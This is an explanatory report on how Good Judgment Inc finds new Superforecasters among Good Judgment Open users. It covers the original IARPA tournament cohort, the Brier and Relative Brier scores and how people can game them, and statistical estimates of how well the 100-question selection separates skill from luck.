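# How Good Judgment Inc recruits new Superforecasters from Good Judgment Open

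## Who were the first Superforecasters, and why does the company need new ones?

Good Judgment Inc sells probability forecasts of political, economic and other events. The forecasts come from a paid network of nearly 200 people whom it calls Superforecasters, a term it has trademarked. The first Superforecasters were volunteers in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. They got the title by finishing in roughly the top 2% for accuracy. The company now finds new ones among the users of its free public website, Good Judgment Open.

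The Good Judgment Project was the university research team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, that won the tournament. Good Judgment Inc is the company that grew out of the project in 2015. Good Judgment Open, or GJ Open, is the company's website, where anyone has been able to make forecasts since September 2015. In this report, the original cohort means the Superforecasters the project picked during the tournament, and recruits are those who have joined since then through GJ Open.

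### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the tournament under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. It wanted better ways of collecting probability estimates from many people and combining them into a single forecast. Five university-based teams competed. Each built its own platform and ran its own contest, but all used the same questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains, so no team could look good by choosing easy ones.

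Over four years, thousands of volunteers gave the Good Judgment Project more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Every question had a deadline and an answer an outsider could check. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Others dealt with oil prices or clashes in the East China Sea. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their estimates as often as they liked until a question closed.

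The project won easily. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. The paper attributed the largest share of the advantage, about 35%, to the statistics of combining forecasts, and roughly 10% each to better recruitment, training and teamwork. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, and the project continued alone for two more.

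### The Brier score

IARPA used the Brier score to judge the teams, and the project used it to judge its volunteers. The score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecaster's probabilities. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that was certain and wrong.

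Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening and a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it does not, the score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A forecaster who answers 50% gets 0.5 either way.

Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score under this rule. If someone believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is smallest, and therefore best, when q equals p. For a person who believes 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.32, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.40.

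The project averaged each person's scores over days as well as over questions, so it helped to reach the right answer early. But a raw average also depends on which questions someone attempted. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so a question about lethal confrontations in nearby seas resolved as yes, which the best forecasters had thought unlikely. Teams with training averaged 1.44 on it, worse than untrained people working alone, while anyone who had skipped the question avoided a bad score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) therefore standardised the scores within each question when they compared groups of volunteers in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

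### How the project chose the original cohort

The volunteers came through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers. Those who met the requirements were mostly American and 83% male, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The top 2% therefore came from a group that was already very unusual.

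The project then randomly assigned the volunteers to twelve experimental groups. Some got no training, and others took one of two 45-minute courses. Within each of these three training conditions, people worked in one of four ways: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts and the price serves as the probability.

After that they forecast for the rest of the tournament year. Mellers and colleagues scored 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second, and 161 ran in the third. Anyone who answered 25 in a year qualified for a payment of $150, later $250, regardless of accuracy. Most people answered more than that, and the average was 48 in the first year. Michael Story, who joined as a university student and became a Superforecaster, said in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) that he answered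 around 100 a year for $250 in Amazon vouchers.

At the end of the first year, the project chose the five best forecasters from each of the twelve groups, 60 people in all. Accounts of the project call them the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is nearer 2.7%. They were not necessarily the 60 most accurate forecasters. Volunteers with training or teammates did better on average, so the sixth-best person in a strong group may well have been more accurate than the fifth-best in a weak one.

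The project put these 60 into five teams of 12 for the second year, and it continued to name a top 2% at the end of each year. Some experts it had consulted informally warned that the winners had been lucky and would soon do worse, or that the title would make them conceited. Others thought that able people would improve further by working with people of similar ability.

The elite teams were more accurate, as the optimists had expected. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, they averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in the first week, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for ordinary teams. In the last week, they averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

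It is harder to say why they did so well, because the project had changed several things at once. It had picked these people for their past accuracy, surrounded them with other good forecasters and given them a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned experiments to find out how the same people would have done without the title. Selection clearly had some effect, since about 70% of Superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes the figure from Tetlock's book. But the second-year scores come from a selected group in an unusually good setting, so they don't show how accurate each member would have been alone.

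Jean-Pierre Beugoms, a military historian, was in the first group. He heard about the project from Nate Silver's blog and joined partway through the first year, as he recalled in an interview with Good Judgment. The project gave him the average score on every question that had already closed, which put him in the middle of a group of about 270. He finished second and joined a team of 12. In autumn 2015, he accepted the new company's invitation to forecast professionally. He credits his teammates with much of his later improvement.

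Warren Hatch was working on Wall Street when he read one of Tetlock's books, looked up the author's website and found an invitation to take part in the project. He told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that after a while some of his better teammates disappeared because the project had moved them to the elite teams. Hatch began to copy them by forecasting more often, writing out his reasons and revising his numbers when news came in. In the second year, the project invited him to the elite teams too. He is now the company's chief executive.

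### The "30% better" claim

Superforecasters owe some of their fame to the claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by 30%. The figure became public in November 2013, when David Ignatius of The Washington Post reported it for the project's "top forecasters". The Washington Times (2014), citing NPR, applied it to the top 1%. Members of the project repeated the claim in a 2017 paper, and Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the company, still gave a figure of "over 30%" for the Superforecasters.

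The study that people usually cite for it tested Superforecasters together with ordinary forecasters, not on their own. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with intelligence analysts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' forecasts came from the intelligence community's internal prediction market, which *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) describes as having broad participation from across that community. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts came from its most accurate formula for combining the probabilities that volunteers had stated directly. The formula gave more weight to volunteers with better records, then pushed the combined figure closer to 0 or 1. The resulting forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

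*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the published comparisons by the research consultancy Arb, calls the 30% claim a common misconception. It also points out that the two sides had used different methods. When the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts had in theirs. Some of the 34.7% therefore probably came from the formula, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if their forecasts had been combined in the same way.

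Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since conceded that imprecise language on its website added to the confusion. They wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual Superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that there was no prediction market just for Superforecasters until the tournament's fourth year. In that year, they added, the project's data scientist found no statistically significant difference between the Superforecasters' market and the formula that had beaten the analysts a year earlier.

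That makes it plausible that Superforecasters alone would also have beaten the analysts' market. But the argument is indirect, because it combines results from two different years, and failing to find a difference between two methods is weaker than evidence that they are equally good. The study supports only the narrower claim that the project's best method, with Superforecasters among the contributors, beat one particular market of analysts by about a third.

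### Why the company recruits

The Good Judgment Project gained new Superforecasters as a by-product of its research. IARPA paid for a contest in which thousands of people answered the same questions, and every year the project could select another top 2%. By the last season it had 260 Superforecasters, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the project. That source of new Superforecasters ended when the tournament closed.

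Popular Science lists the company's main lines of business as consulting, training workshops and access to Superforecasters, with interest from finance, energy, logistics, philanthropy and defence. The company also took on subjects that the tournament had left out, such as US elections and domestic policy, which Beugoms had missed. It is still in business more than a decade later. Good Judgment says its Superforecasters contributed to The Economist's guide to 2026, published in November 2025.

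Without newcomers, the group can only shrink. Beugoms remarked with some pride that five of the top seven forecasters from his first-year group were still active for Good Judgment around 2020, but the other two had stopped. Today's network of nearly 200, including recruits, is smaller than the 260 of the final season. If the 260 figure is right, at least 60 of the original cohort have left or never turned professional.

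Replacements are slow to find because a track record takes many months and many questions to build. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, a researcher at Durham University, ran a smaller search with 314 people over nine months and found two who met the required standard. The company can't easily hire such people from elsewhere, and it no longer has a government agency to pay for the search. But it has GJ Open, where members of the public forecast unpaid on questions the company can score, and the best of them may be asked to join.

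## How does a GJ Open user become a Superforecaster?

A GJ Open user becomes a Superforecaster by forecasting on at least 100 questions, beating the crowd consistently, getting through a selection round that the company holds each autumn, and completing a three-month probation. The company sets out this route on a web page called "How to Become a Superforecaster". A commenter quoted the page on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, under Bayesian's question *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*

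Users can accumulate the 100 questions over several years. Those who consistently beat the crowd are then "automatically eligible" for the autumn selection, and the company may offer them a trial engagement, which appears to be the same as the probation. Eligibility does not guarantee a place, and Good Judgment tells GJ Open users elsewhere that top performers "can compete for a chance" to join.

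The company says it looks at many metrics but names only four. It pays most attention to a user's average accuracy score per closed question. It also considers the quality of the user's comments, whether the user is collegial, and whether they have complied with the site's Terms of Service. Software can calculate the score, but a person has to judge the comments and collegiality.

### Why 100 questions?

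The company presents the 100 questions as an objective test for people who think they have the ability. A shorter test would depend heavily on luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forum post by a GJ Open user, reports rankings from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile on different sets of questions. The best result came from a set of a dozen. On many of them the user had forecast something like 20% when the crowd forecast was 40%, and none of the events happened. The user admitted this took luck even if 20% was right. If all twelve had been independent events with a 20% chance, the probability of none happening would have been 0.8¹², or about 7%.

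Short contests also give people a reason to gamble. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) warn that the Superforecaster title can distort forecasts, because finishing above a cut-off is a different goal from being accurate. They simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds and competed against about 30 others on five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, but could raise that to 17.3% by misreporting on two of the questions. Once a contest had about ten questions, distorting one of them helped much less. The simulation used the scoring rule of another site, Metaculus, but it suggests that a candidate with 100 questions has little to gain from gambling on a few of them.

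### The Relative Brier Score

GJ Open's accuracy score, now called the Relative Brier Score, compares a user with others who forecast on the same question. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann give the exact formula in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (2020). They worked through it using data from tournaments they ran on Cultivate Labs software, which GJ Open also uses.

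The software first calculates the user's Brier score for each day on which the user had an active forecast. A forecast stays active until the user changes it, and days before the first forecast don't count. For each of those days, the software also finds the median Brier score of everyone with an active forecast, and subtracts it from the user's. It averages the differences, then multiplies the result by the share of the question's life during which the user was active:

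Relative Brier Score = (user's average Brier score − average of the crowd's daily medians) × (days active ÷ days open)

Suppose a question is open for 100 days. A user joins on day 41 and averages 0.20 over the remaining 60 days, while the crowd's median averages 0.30 over the same days. The difference is −0.10, and the user's score is −0.10 × 0.6 = −0.06. A negative score means the user did better than the crowd. Scores can range from −2 to 2.

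With the same advantage from the first day, the user would have scored −0.10. Someone who beat the crowd by only 0.08 on all 100 days would score −0.08 and finish ahead of the more accurate user who started late. A good forecaster therefore gains by answering questions as soon as they open. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes the result as partly an activity score.

For someone who does worse than the crowd, the multiplication has the opposite effect. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which four people forecast an event that does happen, on a question open for two days. Lower scores are better. Two people say 75%, and the one who forecasts from the first day scores −0.5, while the one who forecasts only on the second day scores −0.25. The other two say 25%, and with the same timing they score 0.5 and 0.25, so the latecomer does better. Schuler and colleagues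 think the latecomer should do worse, having had more information and still got it wrong. They proposed a replacement that gives more weight to late errors and assigns the worst possible score, 2, to any day without a forecast.

### Updating

Candidates also gain by revising their forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within a year, and it doesn't. Alice forecasts 20% on the first day and never updates. Bob starts at 30% but lowers his forecast steadily to zero over the year. Alice's Brier score is 0.08 every day. Bob's is 0.18 on the first day, but it falls to 0.08 after four months and averages 0.06 over the year, which is better than Alice's.

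Readers of *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* disagreed about whether someone like Bob deserves to win. One argued that he does, because anyone consulting the two forecasts on a random day would do better to trust the forecaster who keeps up to date. Another replied that an employer should see it differently, because if a forecaster neglects old questions only for lack of motivation, the employer can fix that by paying them.

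That objection applies to GJ Open, where people work unpaid in the hope of a paid position. But according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the company's professionals revise the forecasts it sells whenever new information justifies it. The company therefore has good reason to look for people who have already shown that they will do this, though it probably overlooks some able forecasters who don't have much free time.

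### Improving the score without forecasting better

Because the company looks at an average per question, candidates can also improve their results by choosing questions carefully. Suppose the median forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, and a candidate knows it won't happen. The candidate says 0% and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, but the crowd's score is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so the candidate's Relative Brier Score can't be better than −0.005. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to average below about −0.05, so a perfect answer to this question would make such a person's average worse. Candidates do better on questions where they expect the crowd to be badly wrong. Spotting those questions is a useful skill, but clients also need answers to questions on which the crowd is nearly right.

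Questions that close as soon as an event happens cause a more serious problem. The software multiplies by the share of days a forecaster was active, but it counts only the days the question was open. If a question meant to last a year closes after two weeks, someone who was active from the start counts as active 100% of the time.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* works through an example. An event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for the full 52 weeks. A forecaster enters some probability p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, the score depends entirely on p. If it doesn't, those two weeks are only 2/52 of the total, and the forecaster is perfectly right for the remaining 50. Leaving out the crowd's score, which the forecaster can't control, the expected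 score is proportional to

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is about 74%. On GJ Open's scale, entering 74% gives an expected score of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the honest answer of 10%. Honest forecasts are no longer guaranteed to do best on average when the Brier score is multiplied by participation.

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter relative to the whole question. For an event that has a 1% chance of happening, and can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the paper gives 99.86% as the best forecast to enter. That seems to be an error, since the paper's formula gives about 88%, but even 88% is far from the honest forecast of 1%.

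Sempere and Lawsen looked for signs of the problem in a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They judged that the crowd's probability was too high at the start, as their argument predicts, though they doubted anyone had inflated it on purpose. A single question is weak evidence, and a crowd's probability can be too high for many other reasons. Mathematically, a candidate can still get a better score than someone who forecasts more honestly, whether or not anyone exploits this. The company could catch this by examining the forecasts behind a good average, but it hasn't published whether it does.

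### Comments and collegiality

The company says it considers comments because its partners and clients want to understand the reasons for a forecast. Another good argument for considering them is that it gives candidates a reason to share what they know. Sharing can otherwise put a user at a disadvantage, because explaining a good forecast helps others improve theirs and raises the standard the user has to beat. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that this may be why most forecasts on GJ Open have no comment. They found that nine of the ten leading users on Metaculus had commented on no more than 21% of the questions they forecast.

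Good writing can also mislead people who judge forecasters by it. One reader of *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* thought the respect of other forecasters was the best sign of ability available in 2020, but suspected that being articulate wins more respect than it should and that forecasters give too much credit to complicated explanations. Staff who read candidates' comments could easily make the same mistakes.

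The company says collegiality matters because Superforecasters have to work well together. They discuss clients' questions in teams on a private platform. Staff can find some evidence of how a person treats others on GJ Open, mainly in comments and replies, but disagreeing politely with strangers isn't the same as working in a team for months.

A commenter discussing Bayesian's chances of becoming a Superforecaster complained that this process left a lot of room for subjective judgment. It does, but a purely numerical rule would expose the company to all the problems described in the previous section.

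### The Terms of Service and the use of AI

The company says it "goes without saying" that candidates must comply with the Terms of Service, and gives no further reason. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a user could cheat by opening several fake accounts and making bad forecasts with them, which would make the crowd's forecasts worse and improve the user's own relative score.

A newer problem is that a chatbot can write a convincing comment in seconds. The selection criteria don't mention AI, so any restriction would have to come from GJ Open's terms, which candidates should check before using a chatbot to write forecasts or comments.

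The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the research organisation RAND runs on the same Cultivate Labs software as GJ Open, has an explicit policy on AI use. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) allows people to use AI for research, but they have to name the model that produced any text and add their own analysis. Administrators can delete comments that appear to be written directly by AI, and can remove people who keep posting them. RAND has these rules because it passes forecasters' explanations on to government officials, who expect original thinking. Good Judgment Inc has a similar interest in its candidates' comments, but RAND's rules don't apply to GJ Open.

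### How long it takes

Because selection happens in autumn, the starting date matters. In July 2020, a man who had been forecasting on other sites asked people to estimate when he would become a Superforecaster if he decided to try. He would move all his forecasting time to GJ Open and give up after two years at the latest. He would also choose questions for their value to his candidacy rather than for their usefulness to the world, which an average score gives forecasters an incentive to do.

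One respondent thought July might be the worst time to begin, because the new forecaster's hundredth question probably wouldn't close until the end of 2020, too late for that autumn's selection. His first realistic chance would be in autumn 2021, so he would have to keep forecasting well for more than a year. If he missed that round, the respondent expected him either to quit or to fall short again in 2022. Even if he succeeded in 2022, he might not have the title before 2023. The respondent put the forecaster's chance of becoming a Superforecaster within two years at 36%.

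One person made that estimate quickly for one unusually keen forecaster, allowing for the chance that he might lose interest. It is weak evidence of the success rate of candidates in general, which the company doesn't publish. The person who made it also assumed that only closed questions count toward the 100. The company doesn't quite say so, but an average per closed question would make little sense otherwise.

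The exchange also shows that the 100-question minimum and the autumn selection date from July 2020 or earlier. Both still appear in the text quoted in the discussion about Bayesian, where bettors gave Bayesian a 23% chance of becoming a Superforecaster in the period up to 2027. Bayesian felt able to match Superforecasters on some subjects, particularly AI, but had little interest in geopolitics and wasn't very motivated. One commenter, who hinted at recent experience of the process, thought qualifying was about as hard as making large profits on Manifold.

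### Probation and the title

Candidates who complete the three-month probation become full Superforecasters. Until then, they can't use the trademarked title, according to the same commenter. In the Good Judgment Project, contest results were enough to earn the title, but now someone can have an excellent public record on GJ Open and still not be a Superforecaster.

The company hasn't published what candidates do during probation or what they have to achieve to pass. Three months is a short time to measure accuracy, since many questions stay open longer. Probation may mainly test whether candidates update regularly, explain their reasoning and get on with a team, which three months is long enough to show.

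Good Judgment Inc also doesn't publish a cut-off for the Relative Brier Score, a definition of beating the crowd "consistently", or the weights that staff give to accuracy, comments and collegiality. Nor does it publish what Superforecasters earn or whether an unsuccessful candidate can appeal. Some of this secrecy may be sensible. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* speculates that the exact selection method is private because people would try to game it, and a known cut-off would encourage candidates to avoid any question that might spoil their average. Publishing the pay and any appeals procedure wouldn't carry that risk, and would help people decide whether a year or more of unpaid forecasting is worth it.

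## How selective is the process, and does it find skill rather than luck?

People often describe Superforecasters as the top one or two percent of forecasters, which is roughly right for the original cohort, but Good Judgment doesn't appear to have given a percentage for recruits. Its website refers only to "top performers", and the recruitment text quoted under Bayesian's question gives no figure.

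The figure probably comes from the Good Judgment Project's old rule of promoting the top 2% each year and from Karvetski's 2021 white paper for the company, in which Superforecasters made up 1.5% of the sample. That sample consisted of people who answered a particular set of questions. The 1.5% can't serve as an acceptance rate because it doesn't depend on how many candidates the company rejected.

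Even the original 2% depends on who is counted. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the number of volunteers as 2,800 rather than 2,246, which would make the first 60 Superforecasters 2.1% of them rather than 2.7%.

### Two percent of whom?

Good Judgment Inc doesn't publish how many GJ Open users it recruits each year or how many are eligible, so its selection rate is unknown. The site has more than 100,000 users, but only those who have forecast on at least 100 questions are eligible. If the company hypothetically recruited ten people a year, it would be taking about 0.01% of all users. It would be taking 1% of eligible users if there were 1,000 of them, and more than 3% if there were 300.

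The eligible group is probably a small fraction of the total, because most people who sign up for forecasting sites do very little. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* gives figures for one team in a 2018 IARPA tournament. Of 1,939 volunteers who registered and took about 50 minutes of tests, only 559 made any forecasts, and 326 made five or more. Those 326 answered an average of 14 questions.

In an undated comment on Good Judgment Open, written when the site had about 18,000 players, a member of the original cohort described trying to count its best users. The commenter and a fellow Superforecaster found 21 people with at least 20 scored questions, good accuracy scores and a score ratio below 0.8, meaning a Brier score more than a fifth lower than the crowd's median. The commenter concluded that these people were better than 99.9% of players, whereas the original cohort had only needed to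 reach the top 2%. But many of the 18,000 had probably never answered 20 questions. If 1,000 of them had, the 21 would be the top 2.1% of that group, about the same as the original cohort's cutoff.

The size of the network doesn't show how many recruits join each year either. If all 260 Superforecasters reported for the project's final season had joined the company, the network would have shrunk by about six people a year to reach its present size. Five recruits and eleven departures a year would produce that decline, as would twenty recruits and twenty-six departures.

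### How far luck can carry a candidate

Even a contest decided by chance, such as coin tossing, has a top 2%. Slate Star Codex asked whether the Good Judgment Project's first sixty superforecasters had been lucky, and the same question applies to anyone with a good record on GJ Open.

Luck alone could make some users look like good forecasters. Suppose 1,000 users are all exactly as good as the crowd, so each would have a long-run average Relative Brier Score of 0. Suppose also that luck makes each user's score on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the questions are independent, the average over n questions has a standard error of 0.2/√n, which is 0.02 for 100 questions. In a normal distribution, the best 1% are at least 2.33 standard errors better than the mean. The ten luckiest users would therefore each average about −0.047 or better, which is close to the −0.05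 that Sempere and Lawsen regarded as typical of good forecasters.

| Questions answered | Standard error | Average score of the luckiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | −0.147 or better |
| 25 | 0.040 | −0.093 or better |
| 100 | 0.020 | −0.047 or better |
| 400 | 0.010 | −0.023 or better |

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 users really are better than the crowd, with a long-run average of −0.05, and that the company considers everyone who scores −0.05 or better. After 25 questions, about 25 of the skilled users would pass, along with about 100 of the other 950 who were lucky. After 100 questions, about 25 skilled users would still pass, but only about 6 of the others would. Requiring 100 questions would therefore raise the share of skilled users on the list from about one-fifth to about four-fifths, though the company would still miss half of them.

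Other platforms have accepted much shorter records. Foretell, a forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, invited 50 people to become paid "Pro Forecasters" in 2021. Most qualified through high scores on at least 10 questions and extensive participation, while a few were chosen for their high rankings on other sites, including GJ Open (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*). Luck affects an average over 10 questions about three times as much as an average over 100. But Foretell was offering monthly pay for at least ten hours' work rather than a professional title, so mistakes in selection mattered less.

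GJ Open's 100 questions may also provide less evidence than 100 independent questions would, because some of their outcomes are related. A user who correctly expects a pandemic to get worse will do well on questions about cases, deaths, travel bans and the stock market for that one reason. Suppose the 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The record then contains only as much information as 33 independent questions, and the luckiest 1% would average −0.081 or better. In an extreme example, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who publish their records, ranked fourth on the betting site Insight Prediction in September 2022 because of one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

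Users also choose their own questions. Those who prefer questions on which the crowd is badly divided will have larger wins and losses, so luck will affect their average scores more. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the luckiest 1% after 100 independent questions would average −0.070 or better. Because the company selects every autumn from cumulative records, a user who narrowly misses out one year may get in through luck the next.

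### Does accuracy last?

Luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so a better test is whether people who have done well continue to do well. In the original cohort, they did. Roughly 70% of Superforecasters kept their status each year, which AI Impacts treats as proof that their success wasn't mostly luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reported that their performance didn't show the expected fall towards the average in either of two consecutive years.

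AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book, reports a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next across all the project's forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's scores predicted the next year's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all.

The 70% who kept their status is more than a correlation of 0.65 would predict. If performance followed a normal distribution, that correlation would put only about 27% of one year's top 2% in the top 2% again the following year. One likely explanation is that the project had moved its Superforecasters into elite teams, which improved their scores. "Keeping status" may also have been easier than finishing in the top 2% of everyone. Either way, the correlation is a better guide than the 70% to how much selection can achieve by itself. The average member of a top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations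 better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, the same people would be about 1.6 better the next year, so a company that recruited them could expect very good scores, but not as good as the ones that got them selected.

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) took 515 people from the project who had forecast alone rather than in teams, and randomly divided each person's questions into two halves averaging about 21 questions each. After adjustment for question difficulty, the correlation between scores on the two halves was 0.74, which is high for such short records. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the correlation would be about 0.93 with 100 questions in each half.

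But a random split makes prediction look easier than it is for a recruiter, who needs to know how someone will do next year. Both halves come from the same period, when the forecaster had the same habits and amount of free time, and closely related questions can land in opposite halves. Researchers who compared the project's end-of-season rankings found correlations of only 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, which ranked traders by earnings, the correlations were lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

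It isn't clear why these figures are so much lower than the 0.65 in Tetlock's book. The comparisons may have covered different seasons or different people, and rankings may be less stable than the scores behind them. With a correlation of 0.44, the average member of the top 2% would still be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the mean a year later, ahead of roughly 86% of forecasters.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found similar persistence in the 2018 tournament. It ordered the 188 questions by closing date and compared the 326 active volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 with their accuracy on the last 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the measure of accuracy. The volunteers had answered only 14 questions on average, so a much longer record should predict better. In the following season, 547 paid workers answered about 55 questions each, and the correlation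 rose to 0.54. The longer records may not be the only reason for the rise, because the paid workers were a different kind of forecaster from the volunteers.

All of these correlations come from groups with a wide range of ability, including some bad forecasters. It is easier for the company to separate good users from bad ones than to choose among the best. Candidates in the autumn round have all beaten the crowd, so the real differences between them are smaller and luck accounts for more of their ranking. Atanasov and Himmelstein similarly argue that IQ would be a poor predictor of accuracy in a hypothetical tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140.

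Forecasters' accuracy is consistent partly because of effort rather than insight. In the 515 forecasters' records, accuracy correlated more strongly between the two halves for the last forecast on each question (0.83) than for the first (0.68), probably because only some people reliably keep their forecasts up to date. How often someone updated was almost perfectly consistent (0.98). Even so, frequent updaters' scores may fall if they become too busy to keep updating.

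### What comments and probation add

The company's other checks could filter out some lucky candidates. Studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed found that people who wrote longer explanations were slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.22. Mentioning comparison classes, such as how often similar events had happened before, predicted accuracy somewhat better, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Comments are therefore some evidence of skill, but not enough to outweigh a long record of accuracy. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had zero correlation with accuracy.

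Probation tests candidates on new questions, where earlier luck can't help them. But the sample is likely to be small, since half of the project's questions stayed open for 81 days or longer. Suppose 20 questions close during the three months, with the same standard deviation of 0.2 as before. A candidate with no special skill would have a 13% chance of averaging −0.05 or better, and a good candidate, whose long-run average was −0.05, would have the same chance of doing worse than the crowd.

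Staff can learn more from how candidates work, without waiting for outcomes. In the project's data, people who updated often and in small steps tended to be more accurate on other questions. So did people whose forecasts were close to the group's combined forecast, with a correlation of 0.60. Even when half of a person's results were already known, such measures improved predictions of their accuracy on the rest. But a company that relied heavily on agreement with the group might reject someone whose unusual views were right. Good Judgment Inc hasn't said publicly whether it uses any of these measures.

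Good Judgment Inc could also give candidates a test, though the criteria it has named don't include one. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a test that Mark Himmelstein and colleagues developed at the Forecasting Research Institute predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. A test like this would measure skill in a way that doesn't depend on which questions a user chose.

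### What individual records show

One recruit, Leonard Barrett, came seventh of almost 7,000 people in GJ Open's two-year Coronavirus Outbreak Challenge before he received the Superforecaster title, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Leonard Barrett*. That put him in about the top 0.1%, but the challenge covered a single subject, and many of its questions were probably related.

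Success in several contests is harder to attribute to luck than success in one. Jared Leibowich, a Superforecaster and member of Samotsvety, came first of 7,000 people in GJ Open's "In the News 2021" challenge. When the team recorded his results, he was also leading about 3,000 people in the 2022 edition. If rankings were pure chance, the winner of the first challenge would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of leading the second. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for his results, though rankings may reward activity as well as accuracy.

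Samotsvety's page also allows a rough comparison between members with and without the Superforecaster title. Eight of the members it lists as Superforecasters give their GJ Open scores. The ratios of their Brier scores to the crowd's range from 0.63 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.73, so their scores were on average about 27% lower than the crowd's. Four members without the title also give GJ Open scores, and their ratios range from 0.67 to 0.76, with the same mean of 0.73.

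The ratios are more informative than the Brier scores behind them, because members answered different questions. Vidur Kapur, a Superforecaster, has the worst Brier score of the twelve, at 0.276, but the crowd's median on his questions was 0.372, so his ratio is 0.74. Another Superforecaster, @belikewater, has a much better Brier score of 0.208, but the crowd's median on that member's questions was 0.253, so the ratio is 0.82.

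The twelve people are not a random sample, because they belong to a team known for its accuracy, and they reported their own scores. Most of the entries date from May 2023, after at least some of the Superforecasters had been recruited, so they don't always show how a member got the title. Sam Glover's ratio of 0.74, for example, had worsened considerably since he stopped being active in late 2021. With so few people, a real difference of 0.05 between the two groups could easily go unnoticed.

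Even so, the four members without the title had scores comparable to the Superforecasters'. They may have failed the company's other checks, turned down an offer, answered too few questions or never wanted the job. Lacking the title is therefore weaker evidence about someone's forecasting skill than having it.

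## How do the recruits compare with the original cohort?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the recruits with the original cohort. Good Judgment Inc reports the accuracy of its Superforecasters as one group, as do the main studies that use them. The company's figures show that this mixed group forecasts much better than the general public on GJ Open, but not whether the recruits forecast as well as the original cohort.

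### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would separate Superforecasters' scores by how each person got the title, then compare the two groups on the same questions and the same days. Otherwise, one group could score better just because it had easier questions or forecast later, when more news was available.

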